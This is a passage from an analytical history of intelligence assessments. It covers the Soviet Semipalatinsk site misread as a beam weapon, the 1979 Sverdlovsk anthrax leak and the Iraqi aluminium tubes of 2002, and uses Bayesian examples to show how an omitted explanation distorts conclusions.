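An Air Force scientist in Ohio had linked the site to beam weapons long before there was any atmospheric evidence. When the theory met resistance, Keegan recruited young physicists to answer the objections. A panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board studied his case for three days and rejected nearly all of it, arguing that nobody could control or stabilise such a beam. Within months, Keegan's team said that it had overcome every objection and that Soviet scientists had already solved the problems.

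Colby then asked the CIA's Nuclear Intelligence Panel to look at the evidence. Robinson, relying on unnamed officials, many sympathetic to Keegan, wrote that the panel found no technical errors in the Air Force's analysis. It also accepted that Soviet laboratories were working hard on the technologies a beam weapon would need. But it would not accept the Air Force's conclusions about the site.

One official said the CIA's advisers at first doubted that the Soviets could perfect some seven critical technologies there without American intelligence noticing. It was reasonable to draw a conclusion from missing evidence, as Roland Inlow did about the missile force. Keegan's team replied with evidence of Soviet progress in all seven fields, but much of it came from research institutes elsewhere and did not show that anyone had combined the technologies near Semipalatinsk.

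After the article appeared, President Carter said there was no likelihood of a Soviet breakthrough that would endanger the United States. Harold Brown, his defence secretary, called the claim "without foundation". The CIA said it did not believe the Soviets had achieved such a breakthrough, and Bobby Inman, acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress much the same. The New York Times' *Soviet Breakthrough Is Reported in Work on an Anti-Missile Beam* (1977) quoted a Pentagon statement calling the possibility "remote". But a Pentagon official told the newspaper, "There's no question they're working on something."

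Aviation Week's editorial made a much stronger claim than the article it accompanied. Robinson had written that the seven events detected at Semipalatinsk "may be related" to a beam weapon. The editorial claimed "hard proof of eight successful Soviet tests". The eighth was apparently an experiment at another site, near the Caspian Sea.

Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made the best short criticism. He said that one worst-case assumption might turn out to be right, but a conclusion that needed a whole group of them never would. "Never" is too strong, but each added assumption makes the conclusion less likely. If a weapon needs seven separate advances and each has an independent 80% chance of having happened, the chance that all seven have happened is 21%.

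The sceptics were right that the site was not a beam weapon, although some of their reasons were poor. The United States had tried to build a particle-beam weapon in a project called Seesaw and given up after several years. Several members of the Air Force panel had worked on Seesaw, and Keegan's supporters complained that these scientists thought the Soviets could not succeed where they had failed. Some of the sceptics' engineering objections were also wrong. Answering those objections made a beam weapon look more feasible, but added no evidence that the site contained one.

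### The explanation missing from the list

According to Robinson, the CIA's advisers and other physicists proposed about 20 other explanations of the site. He described two of them, a test site for supersonic ramjets (jet engines that use an aircraft's own speed to compress the air) and a test site for commercial nuclear reactors. A nuclear rocket would have combined features of both, the ramjet's stream of hot gas and the reactor. The Air Force said it had disproved all the alternatives, at least to its own satisfaction. Eliminating 20 explanations would have made a beam weapon more likely, but it could not prove that the site was one unless the true explanation was either the beam weapon or one of those 20.

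Pike wrote that there was no indication anyone had suggested a nuclear rocket. The declassified papers are consistent with this but cannot prove it, since most of the 20 suggestions are unknown. Colby told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger only that the site had some unknown nuclear function and might be of high scientific interest.

In 1974, the CIA asked Pat Price, a supposed psychic in California, to describe the site from its map coordinates. D. Stillman, a nuclear analyst at the Los Alamos laboratory, reviewed the results in *An Analysis of a Remote-Viewing Experiment of URDF-3* (1975), according to Ersby (2017), in *Pat Price's remote viewing of URDF-3, Semipalatinsk, USSR in 1974*. Stillman wrote that he had wanted the method to work because it might help to establish the site's "true purpose", so in December 1975 an analyst who knew the site well still regarded its purpose as unknown.

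After Price mentioned a crane, an experimenter telephoned and told him to concentrate on it, and he drew one much like the real crane. He also described a swimming pool, a 500-foot antenna and a domed building that did not exist. Stillman judged the experiment a failure because someone with no other information could not have separated the true details from the false ones. Price had also said that the Soviets launched rockets from the area and were testing equipment for their space programme. This was closer to the truth than Keegan's theory, but it had no value as evidence, because the experimenters had told Price that the target was a military research and test area, and most of what he said about it was wrong.

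By 1991 the CIA knew that the Soviets had tested nuclear rocket fuel at Semipalatinsk. Its research paper on Soviet space reactors, finished a year before the visit, reported that environmental concerns had prevented such tests there since 1985. Soviet scientists were by then discussing their work at conferences, so the agency may have learned of the tests from them rather than from photographs. Censors have removed most of the paper's section on rockets, and what remains does not show when the CIA first connected the tests with URDF-3.

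A simple calculation shows how much leaving out an explanation can matter. Suppose an analyst considers only two explanations for the site, a beam weapon and an ordinary laboratory, and thinks them equally likely. The analyst then learns about the hydrogen, which they would expect to find at 10% of beam weapon sites and 1% of laboratories. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the probability of a beam weapon rises from 50% to 91%.

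Suppose the analyst had also considered that the site might be for a nuclear rocket, but thought this only 5% likely. A rocket site would produce the same evidence 90% of the time.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the hydrogen evidence | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two explanations* | | | |
| Beam weapon | 50% | 0.10 | 91% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 0.01 | 9% |
| *Three explanations* | | | |
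| Beam weapon | 47.5% | 0.10 | 49% |
| Laboratory | 47.5% | 0.01 | 5% |
| Nuclear rocket | 5% | 0.90 | 46% |

The beam is still ten times as likely as the laboratory. But the analyst who was 91% sure of a beam weapon now gives it no better than an even chance, because another explanation, which seemed improbable at first, has become more likely.

The first analyst considered only two explanations and could have noticed that, under them, the overall chance of seeing the hydrogen evidence was just 5.5%. The evidence was much more likely if the site was for a beam weapon than if it was a laboratory, but it was unlikely in both cases. Unlikely things happen, so this didn't prove that an explanation was missing, but it was a reason to ask what kind of site would routinely use and burn so much hydrogen.

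An analyst who cannot think of the missing explanation can still assign it a probability. Suppose the analyst gives 20% to "something else", divides the rest equally between the beam and the laboratory, and guesses that the unknown explanation would produce the hydrogen evidence 10% of the time. The probability of the beam then rises only to about 63%. Nobody can estimate the 10% figure well, because it depends on what the unknown explanation is, but leaving out "something else" gives it a probability of zero.

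American analysts had some excuse for overlooking the rocket. The Soviet Union had not announced a programme, and a nuclear rocket had no obvious mission. Soviet engine tests began only after the United States ended its own nuclear rocket programme, so American decisions were a poor guide to Soviet work on the rocket, although they had been a fair guide to the fate of the Soviet nuclear aircraft. No document shows that analysts ruled out a Soviet rocket because the United States had given up its own, but that would help to explain why they did not think of one.

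Soviet officials made a similar mistake about the American space shuttle. The historian Asif Siddiqi, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars*, says they could not see why anyone would build such an uneconomic vehicle, so they concluded it must have a secret military purpose, perhaps to bomb Moscow.

### Why sharper pictures did not settle it

The satellites had already shown how the spheres fitted together and where the tank cars stood. Sharper photographs would have given better measurements of the same objects, but these would mostly have helped to rule out an ordinary laboratory, because either a beam weapon or a nuclear rocket could explain large steel spheres and liquid hydrogen.

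Suppose the analyst in the example also gets a clear picture of the steel segments, which would appear at half of all beam sites, half of all rocket sites and 5% of laboratories, independently of the hydrogen. If the analyst has left rockets off the list of explanations, the probability of a beam weapon rises from 91% to 99%, which is near certainty in the wrong answer. With all three explanations on the list, it rises only from 49% to 51%.

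More detail could even make an interpretation worse. Analysts who noticed the exact spacing of the sensor rings took it as a sign of a beam, although engineers measuring a gas cloud would also have reason to space their instruments evenly.

A picture of a test would have been more useful. It might have shown a jet of burning gas coming straight out of the reactor building, which would have been hard to reconcile with a beam in an underground tube. But the visitors in 1992 learned that the Soviets had scheduled reactor tests for times when no American imaging satellite could see the site. Early-warning satellites could still detect the heat, but they were not designed to photograph a building. Analysts therefore had good pictures of the site between tests and signs that tests had happened, but apparently no detailed picture of a test.

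The missing pictures were not evidence for or against a beam weapon, just as the lack of pictures of western Cuba in September 1962, when flights avoided the area, was not evidence for or against missiles there. The Soviets did not need to plant false signs of a beam weapon, because hiding the tests removed some of the best evidence against one.

The length of each test might also have helped analysts tell a beam weapon from a rocket engine. Beam weapons of the kind Robinson described would fire pulses lasting a tiny fraction of a second, while a rocket engine has to run much longer to be useful. A steady flame would therefore have favoured the rocket, although Keegan's supporters could have replied that the Soviets were slowly venting hydrogen after a pulse. Analysts could have used this evidence only if they were considering a rocket engine as a possible explanation.

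Pike calls Keegan's mistake one of the major intelligence failures of the Cold War. That seems too harsh on American intelligence as a whole, because the CIA, the Pentagon and the President had all rejected his claim. By calling the site "unidentified", the CIA also acknowledged how little it knew. The agency's own failure was less dramatic but lasted longer, since the site still officially had that label years after satellites had photographed it in detail.

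### Lasers, real and imagined

The Carter administration rejected Keegan's claim but soon increased spending on directed-energy weapons, which attack with lasers or particle beams. Pike says the uproar over the claim provided the political push for the increase. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for experimental technology, began a major effort on space-based lasers. It started work on a chemical laser called Alpha in 1978, awarded contracts for an aiming system called Talon Gold in 1979, and began a project on large optics in 1980. These projects later became part of the basis for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme that critics called Star Wars.

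Keegan's campaign did not start this research. Robinson's own article quoted a Pentagon official who told Congress that the agency was already studying chemical lasers for use in space, and the Navy was already asking for $6 million for its particle-beam work. The dispute probably made it easier to expand programmes that already had supporters. Most of the new money Pike describes went to lasers, although the supposed Soviet breakthrough was in particle beams.

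The Soviets really were interested in directed-energy weapons. In 1976 a Soviet design bureau began studying Skif, an orbital laser weapon. Its engineers expected American analysts to recognise a laser from the carbon dioxide it released, so for a test planned for 1987 they chose xenon and krypton instead, to make the flight look like a civilian experiment. The spacecraft never reached orbit, and according to Smithsonian magazine it did not carry the main laser.

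Keegan was therefore right that the Soviet Union wanted such weapons, but this ambition was weak evidence of what it was doing at one site in Kazakhstan. Researchers there did use one reactor to test ideas for nuclear-powered lasers as well as rocket parts. The American reports also misled some Soviet scientists. The visitors in 1992 heard that many young researchers sent to Semipalatinsk in the 1980s had been thrilled because they expected to work on "Keegan's beam", and were disappointed to find that it did not exist.

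## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and the Soviet biological weapons programme, 1979 to 1994

The weapons programme at Sverdlovsk was real, unlike Keegan's beam weapon, which most officials in Washington had doubted. But an able American biologist with access to secret intelligence found the Soviet cover story plausible for years.

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock whose spores can survive in soil for many years. People usually catch it through the skin while handling infected animals, and more rarely by eating contaminated meat or inhaling spores. The spores can also be used as a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which both superpowers had joined, bans developing and producing such weapons but allows defensive research.

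### Meat or air

In March 1980 the Soviet government told the US Embassy that people in Sverdlovsk had caught anthrax by eating meat from infected animals. American agencies believed that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of the city.

| | Contaminated meat | Airborne release |
|---|---|---|
| Form of disease | Intestinal, with skin infections among butchers | Inhalation |
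| Timing | Cases for as long as people ate the meat | One exposure, with all cases soon afterwards |
| Location of victims | Wherever people bought or ate the meat | Downwind of the facility |

The victims' symptoms could not show whether they had inhaled or swallowed the anthrax. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, explained that either route causes much the same illness because the bacteria release a toxin that spreads through the body.

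The timing of the cases seemed to support the explanation that people had caught anthrax from infected meat. According to textbooks, people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within about a week, and a cloud of spores would blow past in hours. But new patients kept arriving for six weeks, which made sense if families had infected meat in their refrigerators. American analysts also accepted the textbook figure. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that, to explain the later deaths, they supposed some people had eaten cattle contaminated by the escaped spores.

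### The American case in 1980

The first report of an accident appeared in October 1979 in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. That month the CIA treated a biological weapons accident as only one possible explanation of the rumours. Analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

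By March 1980 the agencies were much more confident. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* attributed the outbreak to an accident at the facility and reported a "high probability" that a biological weapons programme was still active there. The committee reasoned that so many victims implied more anthrax than peaceful work would need. It also found the Soviet silence suspicious, because Moscow usually announced natural epidemics.

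Official silence about the outbreak was weak evidence of a military accident, because Soviet policy at the time, as Meselson noted, was to withhold even ordinary health statistics. Local officials had also not been completely silent. One district printed 20,000 leaflets on 18 April 1979 warning residents about anthrax and uninspected meat. Roadblocks and disinfection were consistent with both contaminated meat and a military leak, although their location near Compound 19, a military facility, was stronger evidence of a leak.

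The State Department dissented on one point. It agreed that the accident in April 1979 had involved biological weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence that the facility was producing weapons a year later. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, later said that Soviet leaders had ordered the production facilities scrapped after the outbreak, but that the laboratories moved elsewhere. If so, the State Department was right to be cautious about Sverdlovsk, though the Soviet programme continued.

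### Meselson's doubts

Early in 1980 the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, to examine the evidence. Much of it was second-hand. One source, a doctor who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and then emigrated to Israel, had not treated any of the patients. Meselson also noticed that the sources offered no evidence of intestinal anthrax, without which the American account could not explain the later deaths.

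Meselson may not have seen all the intelligence on the outbreak. In a letter to a colleague, Meselson (1981) wrote that his briefings had gone no higher than the "secret" level, while several CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reports on the outbreak were top secret.

Another reason for his doubt was that Donald Ellis, an American physicist who worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979, noticed nothing unusual. But both explanations involved dozens of deaths and a large public health campaign, so Ellis's failure to notice them was of little help in deciding between contaminated meat and an airborne release. It was mainly evidence against the more lurid reports of a thousand dead and a city under military control.

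Meselson also looked up the villages where a Soviet veterinary journal had reported animal deaths. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalled that four of them lay in a straight line. He thought at the time that a highway might explain this. Wind could also explain it, and comparing the line with weather records for early April would have been a useful test.

### The Soviet doctors' account

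Meselson concluded that someone had to visit the city, and he began asking Soviet officials for permission. In August 1986 they let him travel only as far as Moscow, where he met four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. In April 1988 three Soviet doctors presented their account to more than 200 American scientists and officials.

The Soviet doctors blamed a 29-ton lot of bone meal, an animal feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. They said a plant at Aramil, near Sverdlovsk, had failed to sterilise it properly and put it on sale on 25 March 1979. In their account, animals caught anthrax, and the owners slaughtered them and sold the meat illegally. The doctors counted 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin, and 64 deaths, all from the intestinal form. They said about 30% of the patients worked at one ceramics factory, which had received a shipment of carcasses on 8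 April. They also showed photographs of bleeding in victims' intestines.

Much of the Soviet explanation was true or at least realistic. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, animals had died, and officials had burned suspect meat. These facts made the false explanation harder to expose than a complete invention would have been.

Meselson called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He has since said that he was mainly reporting what the Russians told him and had no strong belief either way. He had gone further than that in his 1988 article, where he wrote that more Soviet documentation could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural. But he also called for more research, including a study of the autopsy material and interviews with survivors.

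David Einsel, a general on the National Intelligence Council, wrote a rebuttal during the 1988 tour, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988). He accepted that the story was plausible but pointed to the doctors' own statistics. Two thirds of the patients were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. He thought this looked more like a workplace accident than infection from family meals.

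The doctors replied that men doing heavy labour got the most meat and that children ate inspected food at school. That might explain the patients' ages, but it explains less convincingly why no two came from the same household. The doctors thought that hundreds or even a few thousand people had eaten contaminated meat. If 3,000 people in households of three had eaten it, and 79 of them fell ill at random, the chance that no two patients shared a household would be about 12%. With 1,000 people, it would be about 0.1%. Families often share the same piece of meat, which would make multiple cases in a household even more likely. An airborne release during working hours could easily infect one member of a family and miss the others.

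### The tissue samples

The collapse of the Soviet Union opened the city to Meselson's team, which arrived in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still had preserved tissue from 42 victims. They re-examined it with David Walker, an American pathologist, and Olga Yampolskaya, one of the doctors who had met Meselson in Moscow in 1986.

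*New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reports that the lymph nodes in the chest had bled in all 42 victims, while those around the stomach and intestines had bled in only nine. This pattern strongly suggested that the victims had inhaled the spores.

The photographs of damaged intestines were genuine but misleading. The pathologists found bleeding in the stomach or intestines of 39 of the 42 victims, but concluded that most or all of it came from bacteria that had spread through the blood from the chest. Such damage was therefore almost useless for telling the two explanations apart. Meselson already had a hint of this. He recorded in his notes on the Moscow talks, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), that the nodes around both the lungs and the intestines were black and dead. His 1988 article mentioned only the nodes that drain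 the intestines.

The pathologists did not know how often intestinal anthrax damages the chest lymph nodes, because nobody had studied the pathology of confirmed cases. The tissue evidence strongly favoured inhalation, but without that frequency nobody could reliably estimate the likelihood ratio. The tissue also could not show where the spores had come from.

### Mapping one day's wind

To find the source, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994) worked out where the victims had been when they were infected. The Russian government had a list of 68 dead, which it used to compensate families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of them, and with nine survivors or their relatives. The team added information from gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists, removed three people whose tissue did not support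 a diagnosis of anthrax, and ended with 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, dead and surviving. They mapped most workers at their workplaces and put pensioners, night workers, the unemployed and people on holiday at home. This placed 57 patients in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it, bringing the total to 60. Counting anyone who lived or worked in the strip made a match easier, but the pattern was already clear with 57.

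A map of home addresses would have been much less clear. According to the study's case list, a dozen patients lived outside the strip but worked inside it. Five others were military reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. Their classes began on Monday 2 April, and they went home every evening. If they caught anthrax at or near the base, it must have been during the day that week.

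The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between the start of the classes and that date, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, when airport observers reported a northerly wind from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. Winds from that direction made up fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of April, so the wind and the strip were unlikely to have lined up by chance.

Livestock deaths in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away, provided a further check. In Abramovo, the most distant village, the first two sheep died on 5 April. Meselson had noticed part of this line in 1980, but he could now compare it with the human cases and the wind.

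These results practically ruled out meat as the main cause. People would have had to buy or eat it mostly along a strip that happened to run downwind from a military laboratory, while animals died further along the same line. The results also made repeated releases over several weeks less likely, because the wind seldom blew that way again.

A single release could cause illness for six weeks because anthrax can incubate for longer than the textbook figure. That figure came from very limited human data and had misled both Meselson and the American agencies. Experiments on monkeys, published in the 1950s and 1960s, had shown incubation periods of up to about 90 days. The longest incubation in a fatal case at Sverdlovsk was 43 days, counting from exposure on 2 April.

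The study did not explain why no patient on the team's list was under 24, even though children lived in the area. Einsel had treated the lack of children as evidence for an accident, but an airborne cloud does not obviously explain it. Older people may have been more susceptible.

### How much anthrax escaped

The size of the release mattered because a large one would have been hard to reconcile with defensive research. DIA concluded in 1986 that a pressurised system had probably exploded and released as much as 10 kilograms of dry spores. It also cited reports of hundreds of deaths and perhaps 1,000 or more cases.

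Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of anthrax spores was released. About 2% of the workers in the ceramics factory's pipe shop, 2.8 kilometres from Compound 19, had died. The researchers worked out what dose would kill 2% of people, and then how large a release would deliver that dose at the pipe shop.

The estimated size of the release depends heavily on how much people differ in susceptibility. If a dose of 8,000 spores would kill half of those exposed, and nine spores would kill the most vulnerable 2%, the release would have been about 4 billion spores, or a few milligrams. If everyone is equally susceptible and it takes 45,000 spores to kill half, the release would have been 150 times as large.

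American weapons specialists thought both figures absurdly low. William Patrick, a veteran of the US biological weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at them. The dose that kills 2% of people is very uncertain, because it is extrapolated from experiments on monkeys. But at least some of the higher American estimates also rested on exaggerated casualties. An Army report in 1981 inferred a release of tens of kilograms from the supposedly large number of deaths.

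The DIA's guide to accidents suggests why the dispute was heated. It associated laboratory work with releases of milligrams to grams, and full production with releases of 50 grams to 300 kilograms. A small release therefore made a laboratory accident more plausible but could not rule out production, because a plant may leak only a small part of what it contains.

### From an accident to a weapons programme

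The outbreak data show that anthrax spores were accidentally released from a military facility, but not whether its staff were making weapons. Meselson and colleagues wrote that they still did not know what work had led to the release. Russian officials said the facility had been developing a vaccine, which was not absurd. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* recounts that a Soviet institute that worked on anthrax had developed a vaccine licensed for people in the 1950s.

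Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, went further in February 1992, when he told President George Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological warfare installation and that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted a military cause. A government has little reason to confess falsely to breaking a treaty, so these admissions were much better evidence than the earlier denials. But Yeltsin gave few details and was repeating what the KGB had told him, and two Russian generals responsible for biological defence and disarmament still expressed doubts.

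One of them, Valentin Yevstigneyev, was still denying a military release in 1998. He said that nobody at the base had fallen ill, although the government's list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19. He also said that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims, and argued that a single military release could not explain this. But the Soviet doctors had reported a single strain and traced the whole outbreak to one lot of bone meal, so several strains would have cast doubt on their account too.

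Researchers later reconstructed the bacterium's genome from the autopsy specimens and found no sign of genetic engineering, according to Infection Control Today. That did not settle the facility's purpose either, because a weapons plant can grow a natural strain.

The best evidence about the programme came from people who had worked in it. Ken Alibek, a defector, had been deputy director of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. He said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Other insiders blamed the accident on a missing filter. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machinery ran for several hours. This account contradicts the DIA's theory of an explosion.

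A State Department memorandum of September 1992 collected accounts from several former participants, who described a programme that had used genetic engineering since the early 1970s to make germs more useful as weapons, for example by making them resistant to antibiotics. Defectors can exaggerate their own importance or say what their hosts want to hear, so claims on this scale needed a physical check.

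Part of that check came in 1995, when Kazakhstan let an American team visit Stepnogorsk, where the Soviets had built a new anthrax plant after the accident. Wampler and Blanton give its estimated capacity as 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days, far more than vaccine research could need. The visit supported the defectors' account of the programme's scale. The victims' tissue and the map could not have done this, because a small defensive laboratory could have caused the same outbreak as one branch of an enormous weapons programme. The American agencies had inferred an illegal programme partly from the size of the release, which they probably overestimated, but the programme turned out to be larger than they had alleged.

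## Iraq's aluminium tubes and the 2002 weapons estimate

American agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, but they made the opposite mistake in Iraq, attributing secret weapons programmes to a government that had given them up. In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded, they judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also judged that it was reviving its nuclear weapons programme, and their main physical evidence for this was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes.

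### The programme missed before 1991

In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a large programme and had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. Iraq kept hiding documents and equipment from inspectors until 1995, when Hussein Kamil, the official who had ordered the concealment, defected.

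The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Commission describes how this surprise influenced later estimates. President George W. Bush had set up the commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. The agencies rightly concluded from the events of 1991 that they could easily miss an Iraqi programme, but for a decade they did not claim to have found a new one. In 1997 they had "no firm evidence" of a revival. Inspectors left in 1998, which gave Iraq more opportunity to work in secret, yet in December 2000 the agencies still thought it had taken no major steps towards a revival.

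In early 2001, analysts learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminium alloy through a Jordanian trading company. Jordan seized the first shipment, about 2,000 tubes from a Chinese factory. Analysts could now measure the tubes themselves, after years of relying on thin and contradictory reports.

CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges. These thin-walled rotors spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope needed for a bomb. Experts at the US Energy Department, which had run the American centrifuge programme, thought Iraq wanted the tubes for the Nasser 81, its copy of an Italian artillery rocket called the Medusa. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had worked in Iraq, agreed with the Energy Department experts.

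### Rotor or rocket?

*Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright 2003) gives the fullest comparison. David Albright had worked with the IAEA's inspectors in the 1990s and publicly opposed the CIA's view before the war. Much of his account of the internal dispute relies on unnamed officials, but the measurements are easier to check.

| | Tubes Iraq sought | 81 mm rocket | Zippe-type rotors | Iraq's carbon-fibre rotor, before 1991 |
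|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 868 mm | 280 to under 500 mm | 614 mm |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 70–100 mm | about 148 mm |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | about 1 mm | 1 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | aluminium alloys | carbon fibre |

The Zippe-type centrifuge was a design of the 1950s, and the CIA thought Iraq might return to something like it.

The tubes' dimensions were strong evidence that they were for rockets. Iraq had imported 160,000 tubes of exactly this size in the 1980s and had declared their use in rockets to the IAEA in 1996. To make a Zippe-type centrifuge rotor, Iraq would have had to cut each tube to less than half its length and machine away about two thirds of the wall thickness.

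The CIA answered that Iraq had once worked on an even older design, the Beams centrifuge, which had thick aluminium rotors, and that Iraq might build whatever centrifuge it could manage without foreign help. This was possible, but Iraq had abandoned the Beams design in 1989 before putting any uranium gas into it. The carbon-fibre prototype it later built with help from German engineers could separate four to five times as much uranium as a centrifuge made from the tubes.

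Iraq might also have ordered rotors in the size of a rocket as a disguise. If it would have done so in one rotor order out of ten, an invented figure, and an order for rockets would always have had these dimensions, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of rockets. That raises the probability of rockets from 50% to 91%. Multiplying in separate ratios for the diameter, wall thickness and alloy would overstate the evidence, because a decision to copy the old rocket would explain all three.

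The alloy alone did little to show whether the tubes were meant for centrifuges or rockets. It was strong enough for a centrifuge rotor, so exporters needed permission to sell it. But Iraq had already used it in rockets, as had Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries.

The CIA's best argument was the tubes' tight **tolerances**, the permitted errors in manufacture. Iraq's first new order allowed only a tenth of the variation in wall thickness that it had accepted in the 1980s, and the CIA asked why anyone would pay for such precision in a rocket that would be destroyed in use. On their own, the tolerances moderately favoured centrifuges. But they were much weaker evidence than they first seemed, because making rotors would have meant machining the wall down to a millimetre, which would have removed the precisely made surface. They were also looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier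 centrifuges. The Department of Energy offered the simpler explanation that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy equipment.

The coating was moderate evidence that the tubes were meant for rockets. Iraq wanted them anodised, which protects aluminium from corrosion. Rockets need this protection because a small pit in the metal can make the motor burst, and Iraq had ruined many of its older tubes by storing them outdoors. Centrifuge rotors do not need it, and machining the tubes into rotors would have removed the coating.

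**The quantity** also suggested that the tubes were for rockets, although CIA analysts saw it as evidence of a huge enrichment plant. Centrifuges made from these tubes would have been inefficient, and tests at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory indicated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one weapon a year. But Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country had ever operated while developing its first nuclear weapons. The order was normal for rocket production, since Iraq was making about 10,000 rockets a year and 60,000 tubes would have lasted six years.

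A plant of 25,000 centrifuges would also have needed 25,000 upper bearings, 25,000 lower bearings and 50,000 end caps. American intelligence found no orders for these parts. Their absence was useful evidence because the agencies had noticed the tube order quickly and had some chance of noticing the others.

**The openness of the purchase** was moderate evidence for the same conclusion, because Iraq had bought parts for its earlier centrifuges much more secretly. The Australian dealer who arranged the Chinese order told Albright that his company had found the request on an aluminium-industry website. A second Iraqi trader later faxed the exact specifications to foreign companies. He had no special security instructions, though he used a code name.

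The CIA's defenders point to the false explanations that Iraq's agents gave. According to a memoir passage quoted in National Review, an agent tried to recover the seized tubes by claiming they were for racing-car parts. Albright describes a similar letter from a Canadian company about car pulleys. When he telephoned the man who had signed it, he found that the man owned the Jordanian company. These lies hardly help to show whether the tubes were for centrifuges or rockets, because United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from buying them secretly for any purpose, and a buyer who wanted them for rockets would also have had to lie.

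### Experts who had not looked up the rocket

The CIA drew confidence from the apparently independent judgment of the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons. The center judged in September 2002 that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. But its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket, which the Department of Energy had published in a report in August 2001. The analysts later said they had not received that report.

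A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa rocket to test whether the tubes were for rockets. In early September 2002 the agency refused, on the grounds that it already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Few other pieces of evidence would have been easier to get or better at showing which use was correct.

Instead, the CIA had a contractor spin the tubes to see whether they were strong enough to serve as centrifuge rotors. The first test reached 60,000 revolutions a minute. Later tests, in January 2003, seemed to show that the tubes were too weak, until the contractor issued a correction that satisfied the CIA but not the Department of Energy. Every agency already accepted that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and even a perfect result would not have shown that it intended to.

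Albright describes how the CIA changed its case in response to criticism. The case's leading advocate, an analyst known as Joe, first argued that a shortened tube had about the same mass as an old Zippe rotor. Energy Department experts pointed out that he had forgotten the end caps and an internal baffle. He added them and offset their mass by assuming a thinner wall. When he briefed the IAEA in January 2003, his comparison table listed two old centrifuges but left out the rocket, the only item that matched in every respect. Like the lists of explanations for the Caspian Sea craft and the Semipalatinsk site, the table omitted an explanation, but this time the analyst knew about it.

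### The October estimate and its two dissents

The nuclear case in the declassified key judgments of the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) relied heavily on the tubes. Most agencies took Iraq's pursuit of the tubes and its attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools as "compelling evidence" of a renewed enrichment effort. They thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2009. The commission reports that they had moderate confidence in their judgment that Iraq had revived the programme.

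The Department of Energy dissented on the tubes but agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented on both points. INR relied on Energy's technical assessment of the tubes rather than making an independent one, but it added other reasons for doubt, including the size of the order, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and the buyers' carelessness about security. It believed that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep related capabilities, but it did not think the evidence made "a compelling case" for a larger effort.

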